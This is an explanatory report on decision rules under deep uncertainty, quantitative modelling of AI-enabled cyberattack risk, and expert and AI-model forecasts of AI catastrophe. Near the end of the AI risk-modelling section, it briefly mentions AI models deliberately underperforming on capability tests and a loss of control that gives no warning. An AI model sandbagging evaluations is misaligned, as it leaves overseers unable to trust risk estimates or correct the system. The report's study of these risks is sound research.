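| Even split | 15 | 7.5 | 65 | 10 |
| All on the third hazard | 30 | 22.5 | 55 | 0 |

Under maximin, all the money goes to the third hazard, because 55 is the lowest figure in the fourth column. The money would go there even if every specialist thought a frequency of 100 barely conceivable. The same reasoning made sense for the vaccine stockpile, where terrorists could choose the worst case, but a plant's lack of preparation does not make a natural hazard more frequent. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

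Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that this is appealing because maximum regret is the furthest an action can be from the best one, whatever the truth turns out to be. Under this rule, the operator splits the money, which has a maximum regret of 10.

An odd weakness of the rule is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the operator could instead spend the $10 million on sealing off part of the plant. This would eliminate the third hazard, but it would obstruct firefighters and raise the frequency of fires to 35. The maximum regret for the even split then rises from 10 to 30, because sealing would have been much better if the third hazard's frequency is high. Spending everything on the third hazard still has a maximum regret of 22.5, compared with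 27.5 for sealing, so the operator now chooses it and moves $5 million to the third hazard.

Analysts can combine this rule with expected value. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures taken from the literature. Within each structure, the analysts average over uncertain parameters. They then pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the structures, without assigning probabilities to the structures themselves. This is a reasonable compromise when people can agree on probabilities for a model's parameters but not on which model to use.

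### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with the options and looks for conditions under which they fail. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, to improve decisions rather than predictions.

The plant's only uncertain number is the third hazard's frequency. Equipment failures add 20 in a million per year to every total. If the operator spends all the money on fires, the plant exceeds its limit of 100 in a million per year once the third hazard's frequency is above 72.5 in a million per year, or about 1 in 14,000. With either of the other options, the plant stays under the limit across the whole interval. The operator can ask the specialists whether they can rule out a frequency above 1 in 14,000. If they can't, the even split and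 spending everything on the third hazard are both better by this method than spending everything on fires, and the operator still has to choose between them.

The method therefore leaves part of the decision to judgement. Someone also has to choose the range of futures and the standard for success, and these choices can change the result. For example, the even split would also have failed at a frequency of 200. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends the method for AI, arguing that developers' policies are good at controlling deployment within one company but adapt poorly when their assumptions fail.

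### Catastrophes without a clear upper limit

All these rules give usable answers partly because the plant's accidents have limited consequences. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed what can happen to expected value when they don't. He asked how much consumption society should give up today for one extra unit guaranteed in the future. The unit is worth most if the future turns out to be very poor. If Y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, η is the strength of aversion to risk and β is a discount for time, the answer is

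β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where E means the average over all possible futures. If Y follows a bell curve of known width, the average is finite. But analysts have to estimate the width from limited data. Allowing for that turns the bell curve into one with fatter tails, called a Student-t distribution. The probability of a collapse now shrinks fairly slowly as the collapse gets deeper, while the value of the extra unit grows exponentially. The average becomes infinite, and no finite amount of data can fix it, because such data say too little about extreme collapses. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

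Setting a floor on consumption limits the possible loss and makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the floor. One of Weitzman's examples has a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life on Earth, which he represents as consumption falling to about 0.1 per cent of today's level. By his formula, society should give up as much as 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk. If the floor is 1 per cent, the same formula gives 33 per cent. Nobody has a good reason to prefer one floor to the other.

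Weitzman still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis for such hazards, even though an arbitrary choice determines the result, which looks like a strong argument for keeping them off the common scale. He didn't want economists to carry on as if nothing had changed, but he objected to setting small probabilities to zero just because they are imprecise. He also thought the theorem mattered less for some hazards than for others. For example, the record of past asteroid collisions gives a fairly good idea of how rare large ones are.

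William Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the theorem's particular form. Even without the theorem's infinite result, when possible losses are enormous, analysts should show how their answer changes with the maximum loss they assume.

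### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a simpler thought experiment about extreme stakes. An unarmed mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value.

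One reply to Pascal's mugging is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Pascal reasons this way at the start of the story, and that the mugger doesn't object. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Robin Hanson proposed a similar probability penalty. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, objected that it could penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility.

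Another reply is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this has a drawback. Imagine you are sure to live one more year, and the devil offers to swap that for a 0.999 probability of living ten years. Then he offers a 0.999² probability of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all.

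A theory is reckless if it implies that every trade of a tiny extra risk for a large enough gain is worth making, and timid if it implies that at some point no gain is large enough to justify the risk. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. For harms, the timid view means that beyond some point, extra suffering hardly counts, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially hard to believe.

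In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when it leads to paradox. That is fair, but a safety programme that puts it aside still needs another way to divide its money.

Most catastrophic hazards are far more probable than the mugger's promise. The best guess for the plant's third hazard, 1 in a million per year, is 10 billion times Pascal's figure, and people routinely buy protection against events that unlikely. The story is a good reason to distrust an estimate whose only support is the size of the harm, but it gives little reason to ignore a hazard with a known mechanism.

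### What a study would be worth

A rough estimate can also show whether it is worth paying for a better one. Suppose the specialists see a 90 per cent chance that the third hazard's frequency is 1 in a million per year and a 10 per cent chance that it is 100 in a million. The mean is 10.9 in a million, so the operator spends its whole budget on fires and expects a total of 18.4.

Now suppose a study could reveal the true frequency before the operator spends anything. If it is 1, fires get the money and the total is 8.5. If it is 100, the third hazard gets the money and the total is 55. The expected total with the study is

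0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 55 = 13.15

The value of information is the difference, 5.25 in a million per year. The second $5 million spent on fires buys a reduction of 7.5 in a million per year, so at that price the study is worth about $3.5 million.

If the operator had left the third hazard out of the common model, the study would have seemed worthless, because its findings could not have changed the spending. This is one of the best arguments for including even a poor estimate. The calculation can also show that research is pointless. Even if the frequency could be anything from 0.01 to 10 in a million, a thousandfold range, fires would get all the money whatever the study found.

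The estimated value of the study is partly a guess, since it would be a tenth as large if the chance of the high frequency were 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The study is also useful only if its results arrive in time. Weitzman notes that climate change is slow enough to allow some learning, but that the climate responds to emissions with delays of up to centuries, so a clear warning could come too late.

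### Computing a number and acting on it

Most objections to a common scale are objections to acting on one number alone. An operator who worries that a guess will dominate the budget can calculate the mean and then choose by minimax regret. Ellsberg's rule requires both a best estimate and a pessimistic one. Even maximin, which requires no single probability, compares fires and the third hazard in the same unit, severe accidents per year. People who disagree about the probabilities can still divide a budget, but they need a common measure of harm to do it well.

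There are fewer good arguments against computing a number at all. The estimate may cost more than the decision is worth, as with the $500 valve that would prevent the third hazard. A single frequency may also mislead when attackers respond to defences, though analysts can still calculate what each defence would achieve against each attack. And some organisations may treat any number they see as the answer. Their managers would do better with a prescribed test for the third hazard, but someone would still have to decide how much of the fire budget to spend on passing it.

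## Can AI catastrophes be modelled like reactor accidents?

Comparing an AI hazard with fires or earthquakes on a common scale requires estimating how often it will cause harm. Reactor engineers can estimate this for accidents that have never happened by breaking them into steps and counting failures at each step. Several groups have tried the same with AI. Their method works best for cyberattacks, because criminals have been carrying out most of the steps for years, and worst for loss of control, which has no record.

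### What a reactor model takes for granted

A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor assumes that analysts can list nearly all the ways a plant can fail. It also assumes that the plant's parts stay much the same from year to year, and that similar parts have failed often enough elsewhere for analysts to count the failures.

General-purpose AI fits these assumptions badly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a power grid. An analyst can diagram the grid's generators, lines and breakers, see which ones back each other up, and combine their failure rates. Nobody can yet break a neural network down this way, and its decision rules can change with every new release, so last year's failure count may not apply to the current system.

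The list of possible failures is also open-ended. An AI system may find a way to fail that its designers never considered, much as terrorists can switch weapons in response to a new defence. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

When the harm comes from misuse, analysts can avoid much of this difficulty by modelling the attack instead of the AI. Criminals were breaking into company networks long before AI could help them, and police and security firms have some record of how those attacks happened. In a model of the attack, AI only changes how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

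### From an attack scenario to dollars per year

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has built models of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one they calculate

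yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The team started by choosing scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and attacks that AI would hardly affect. The remaining nine range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a leading state's hackers conducting espionage.

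One scenario is ransomware against small companies. A gang of about ten people gets in through a flaw in a public web application, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. For a baseline without AI, the team assumes 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. About 6.4 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

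The 6.4 per cent is itself the product of the gang's chances of success at each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. For instance, the team gives the gang a 65 per cent chance of spreading from the first computer to others, and an 80 per cent chance of encrypting the files and blocking recovery, the final step.

The data behind these figures are patchy because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. One security firm put the average ransom payment in 2024 at $2.73 million, while another put it at about $550,000 in early 2025. As a rough check, the team calculated that ransoms would total about $600 million a year if everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as these gangs do. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms in 2024.

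The team also tested whether its expert review would catch mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

### From a test score to a probability

The team next estimates how AI changes the baseline, using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts assume that a given task is the hardest an AI can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a gang with that AI is to get through a particular step of the attack.

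The ransomware scenario has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert answers 50 questions. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine answered the questions, discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again. Each answer has a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them.

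This is the weakest part of the method, because no data connect a benchmark score to success in real attacks. Some of the pairings are also strained. The team links ransom size to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography, and good encryption might give a gang more leverage in negotiations, but concedes that the two are probably not closely related.

A computer then fits a curve to each answer. Probabilities get a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of gangs get a PERT distribution, which runs from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b* and peaks at *m*:

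mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the peak is 10 gangs and the limits are 5 and 60, the mean is 17.5, and the model assigns zero probability to more than 60 gangs. The experts' ranges also describe their uncertainty about an average, not how bad a single attack could be. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

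Finally, the computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, the random sampling that reactor analysts use. It picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times. Drawing all the values in a round from the same expert preserves any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic about every step.

### Results of the nine models

Human experts gave estimates only for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security specialists. The team also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware scenario and compared their estimates with the human ones. The simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase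 in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones.

The simulated specialists' results for that scenario, in yearly losses, were:

| AI that attackers can use | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

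The range in the first row is about 200-fold. If the curve is roughly lognormal, its error factor is about 14 and its mean is about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value of $103 million. The team compares means, and the closeness of the $103 million to the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the first is the peak of a simulated curve and the baseline is a product of best guesses.

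By that measure, the best AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur invoice fraud. The risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated specialists thought AI tools might mislead or slow down the attackers. But part of the fall came from their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. As with the example plant's third hazard, a narrower range lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so the calculated risk can drop just because the estimators became more confident.

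Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the models can help set priorities. Of the steps in an attack, AI seems to help attackers most with getting in, running their code and doing the final damage, though this varies a lot between scenarios. The models assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't respond. The first assumption raises the estimates, and so does the second if defenders adopt AI quickly.

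The team does not offer a total for cyber risk, because nine narrow scenarios leave too much out. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, shows how much those omissions could matter. It examines data-destroying worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and draws on past worms and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high, and expected yearly damage rose to tens of billions of dollars.

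That is far above the 95th percentile for ransomware against small companies, so a cyber total without worms could miss most of the damage. But the survey figures are conditional on the ability spreading, so anyone adding them to a total must first estimate how likely that is. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, so the answers do not reflect what that model can do.

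### Is the breakdown worth the trouble?

In the discussion under SaferAI's blog post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one critic doubted that multiplying component estimates together improves the final estimate. He would instead show experts the AI model and ask them directly for the yearly damage. In his view, the structure of a PRA adds a lot of information for a reactor but little for cyber risk. A cyber risk model can also omit the considerations that matter most. For example, more criminals will join in if attacks become very profitable, and if losses mount, companies will improve their defences and the easiest targets will run out.

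SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. Older research on elicitation also supports breaking questions down, though SaferAI was unsure whether that applies to its models. The critic answered that agreement on narrow questions may only hide disagreement about the model that combines the answers.

The critic has the stronger argument about the total. Reactor analysts break an accident into steps because they have counts for the individual events, whereas cyber analysts mostly have opinions about both the steps and the total. But a company cannot tell from a single figure for yearly damage which step to defend, and SaferAI's models at least give it estimates for each step that it can dispute. SaferAI would like to collect both direct estimates of the total and detailed estimates of the steps, and use the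 first to check the second, but it has not yet had the time or the money to pay the experts.

### Broad bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover a much wider range of hazards in less detail. Their assessors review an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each hazard, they trace how harm could develop, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then choose severity and likelihood bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

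Murray and colleagues quote the formula for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The bands span orders of magnitude because Wisakanto and colleagues see no basis for precise probabilities when there are few or no past events. Bands are more honest than a figure such as 6.4 per cent, but the uncertainty grows when they are multiplied. Suppose an assessor puts the three probabilities between 0.1 and 1, between 0.01 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01. Their product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. If each band is a factor of ten wide, that range covers three bands, and the assessor has to pick one by judgement.

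Probability bands are enough to distinguish a hazard of about 1 in 100 from one of about 1 in a million. But they are a poor basis for deciding whether a risk close to a limit passes or fails, which is when a reactor regulator most needs a single number.

### A network that triggers a decision

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and compares SaferAI's method with one that Krystal Jackson had proposed with other colleagues. Both methods use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. SaferAI uses them to calculate the damage from a particular attack, while Jackson's method is meant to calculate whether the chance of serious harm has passed a level that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

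A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI model can find serious software flaws, and a 60 per cent chance that companies' defences are strong. The chance of a major attack within a year depends on both:

| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has the ability | 5% | 20% |
| The AI lacks it | 1% | 2% |

Averaging over the four cases gives a 4.3 per cent chance of a major attack, which is below an agreed trigger of 5 per cent. Then the AI passes a test that detects the ability 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to

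(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

and the chance of a major attack rises to 9 per cent, well above the trigger. If every company then strengthened its defences, it would fall to 4.2 per cent and the pause could end.

The network shows which evidence or action would change the decision, which a capability test alone does not. But someone has to estimate every number in the table. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it must be extended to show attackers and defenders responding to each other over time.

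### Borrowing from insurers

Insurers have long dealt with disasters for which they have little claims history. Lloyd's of London, for example, has the insurers in its market estimate their losses from a set of disaster scenarios it prescribes. A 2025 proposal would link written AI catastrophe scenarios to underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a risk and at what price.

An insurer can work with a very uncertain frequency because its contract limits the loss. If a policy pays at most $500 million and the disaster has a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected payment is between $50,000 and $5 million a year. The insurer can charge towards the top of that range or refuse the business. Society's losses have no such limit. A premium therefore reflects only the losses that someone has agreed to pay for, and would leave out most of the deaths in a huge catastrophe.

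### Steps that succeed or fail together

The workshop paper covers cyberattacks, misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and only some forms of loss of control. One of its main criticisms is that most current models treat their parameters as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Suppose an attack has nine steps, and the AI gives attackers either a 20 or an 80 per cent chance at each, with equal probability. If the steps vary independently, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2 per cent. If a single underlying ability determines all nine, the average is

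(0.2⁹ + 0.8⁹) / 2 = 6.7 per cent,

which is 34 times higher. This is the same problem as the shared fault in the two diesel generators, but with more steps it gets much worse. SaferAI deals with part of it by asking about each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and by drawing a whole round of values from one expert.

Modelling all the links directly is a lot of work. Five parameters form 10 pairs that could be linked, and ten parameters form 45. Experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these estimates might add more uncertainty than they remove.

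### Checking a model of something that has not happened

Validation is harder still, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare a model with, as an insurer compares a flood model with flood records, and the model's purpose is to prevent such catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest testing parts of the model. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a hacking challenge with and without AI, and analysts can compare the difference in results with the model's assumption for that step. Analysts can also check whether the ranking of the most important steps stays the same when the inputs change.

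SaferAI has offered one prediction that outsiders could test. One of its ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security firms to be able to detect it. The simulated specialists' published figures are less promising as a test because their most likely value rises only from about 215 to 250 attempts a year. That would be easy to miss in a business where average ransoms can halve or double within a year.

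Workshop participants also raised doubts about simulated experts. These are cheap and fast, but they use one AI system to estimate the danger of others, and their errors may come from the same source. Participants still wanted researchers to test simulated experts, because few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

Another concern is that a model of a few scenarios gives only something like a lower bound on the total risk. If that bound is above a regulator's limit, the system fails, but the regulator learns very little from a bound below it. Pessimistic bounds in reactor studies, by contrast, can show that a plant passes but not that it fails. SaferAI's figures are not strict lower bounds, because some of their assumptions are pessimistic, but they also leave out the risk from scenarios that were not modelled.

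The paper's technical priorities include:

- benchmarks designed for particular attack scenarios
- standards for reporting test results
- ways to judge how much of the risk a set of scenarios covers
- experiments that check parts of a model

The paper also recommends using several models with different structures. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still identify the same defence as the most helpful. Above all, Jackson and colleagues want institutions that can keep building, checking and revising the models, including independent evaluators and legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith. Murray, Wisakanto and Jackson all helped to write the paper, which makes the long list of weaknesses it describes more credible, though their support for more risk modelling is unsurprising.

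### Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

Analysts can already use a common model to compare cyberattacks in dollars per year, see which steps AI makes easier and estimate which defence would prevent the most damage. They cannot yet use it to test whether a risk falls below a set limit. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for ransomware damage to small companies, the scenario would narrowly pass with a mean of about $450 million, but the human experts' larger estimates could easily put it over the limit.

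For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, models so far mostly set out the steps an attacker has to complete, which are obtaining materials, making the weapon and releasing it. AI could help at each step. Analysts have also made conditional estimates. In work described by Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti supposes that the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points, and estimates how much more likely a lone terrorist would then be to cause an epidemic.

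But these weapons have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, and there have been very few attacks to learn from. The absence of a given kind of attack sets a weak upper limit on its frequency. By the 3/n rule, 30 years without one would show only that the frequency is probably below 1 in 10 per year, and a new AI model might make those 30 years irrelevant.

SaferAI's method compares attacks with and without AI, so it has no baseline for loss of control, which cannot happen without AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI paper, calls such scenarios unprecedented by definition. Murray and colleagues thought their method could still apply, since loss of control also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. In the later discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, however, SaferAI agreed that loss of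 control is very different from the nuclear case and described its own work on the subject as "more qualitative in nature".

All these models rely on tests of what an AI can do, and an AI might perform below its real ability on them. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make every estimate based on those tests too low at once, and that the chance of it could outweigh every other parameter. Analysts may eventually notice the error in a cyber model because real attacks exceed the forecast, but with loss of control, the first clear sign could be the catastrophe itself.

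An assessor could still use the workbook from Wisakanto and colleagues to choose a likelihood band for loss of control. One careful assessor might choose 1 in 100 per year and another 1 in 100,000, and there would be no past events or component counts to show which was closer. If someone multiplied the chosen likelihood by the harm of a global catastrophe and added the result to a total for AI risk, the choice of band would determine almost the entire total.

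## How reliable are expert forecasts of AI catastrophe?

Nobody has a causal model that gives a probability for loss of control, so an analyst who wants to include the hazard in a common assessment has to ask people how likely they think it is. Recent estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.3 per cent to more than 20 per cent, and much of that gap comes from differences in what each group counted as a catastrophe.

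### Three sets of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make predictions more accurate. It runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Its survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3 per cent chance by 2030 and a 2 per cent chance by 2050. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. For 2050, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median of 1 per cent if progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid.

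Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published much higher figures in June 2026 from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and companies take no new measures, they gave "catastrophic" an average of at least 10 points for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5 points, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

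The third set of forecasts comes from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 the median was 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050.

| | Expert panel | Delphi study | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable social harm | At least 10% of people die |
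| Figure reported | Median | Mean | Median |
| Chance by 2030 | 0.3% | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | 0.47% |

### Where the seventyfold gap comes from

The Delphi study's highest figure is about 70 times the expert panel's. The study's definition of catastrophic harm includes a total surveillance state and a global collapse of democracy, either of which could happen without deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions, which leaves out the financial and political outcomes that also meet the definition.

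Losses of $100 billion are also plausible. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would total more than $100 billion. An expert who added up losses this way would only have to decide how much of the total to attribute to AI.

Forecasts from FRI's own panel show how much a definition can matter. Its experts also forecast a smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 per cent by 2031, about 50 times the panel's figure for a catastrophe by 2030. The product of two medians is only a rough guide, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Still, the definition could plausibly account for most of the gap. The exact share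 is unknown because no panel has answered both questions.

The choice of average also affects the combined estimate. If five experts give 0.1, 0.3, 1, 10 and 40 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is about 10 per cent. Assumptions about policy made a smaller difference. When the Delphi experts assumed "pragmatic" safety measures, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent.

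The five-level scale probably pushed the Delphi figures up as well, since people who divide points among listed categories tend to give some to each. All 24 risks received figures above 5 per cent, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people.

An earlier survey of 912 college graduates shows how large such effects can be. When researchers asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 2 per cent chance. When the researchers later gave examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. Experts would probably shift less, because they have usually thought about the question beforehand, but the survey did not include them.

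Forecasts also depend partly on who takes part, and so on whom the organiser invites. The Delphi experts rated only risks in their own fields, which may be the risks that worry them most, and some had nominated themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

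MIT's Sloan business school announced that the Delphi figures were far above standard tolerability thresholds. The study cites guidelines for US dams, which limit how often a dam may fail and how many people may die. The comparison is weak because the Delphi figures measure something different, a panel's average belief about a mixture of deaths, losses and political harms.

### AI models as forecasters

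The AI models' figure for 2050 was three times the expert panel's. Different definitions cannot explain the gap, because the two questions were nearly the same. The models' own estimates also varied, from 1.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

FRI argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. Part of that test uses questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, so a forecaster could score well on those questions by copying it. This doesn't show that people are better than AI, because the 527 include the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points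 out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, such tests have also not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

AI models are good at reproducing a panel's conclusions. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had AI models act as a Delphi panel, which cut the time needed from months to minutes. In one comparison, the simulated panel agreed more closely with a human panel than two human panels did with each other. AI is therefore a fast substitute for a panel, but this agreement is not evidence that the panel was right. The models have probably also read the published human forecasts, so their agreement with people is not independent confirmation.

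### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, FRI tried to settle the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and argued about them in teams. Because no one could be rewarded after correctly predicting extinction, FRI rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

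The tournament's definition of an AI catastrophe was also the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table shows the tournament's medians, which Hadshar published in a post written with FRI, alongside the 2026 forecasts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
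| AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 were less than half the specialists' earlier ones, even though AI had improved quickly in between. The two groups were made up of different people, so this doesn't show that specialists became less worried. In 2022, 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

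Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's views, despite rewards for good arguments. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for biological risks and nuclear weapons. We would have little reason to expect this pattern if the estimates rested mainly on evidence about AI. It looks more like a difference in general outlook, which would also explain why four months of argument changed so little.

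By mid-2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all topics. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk.

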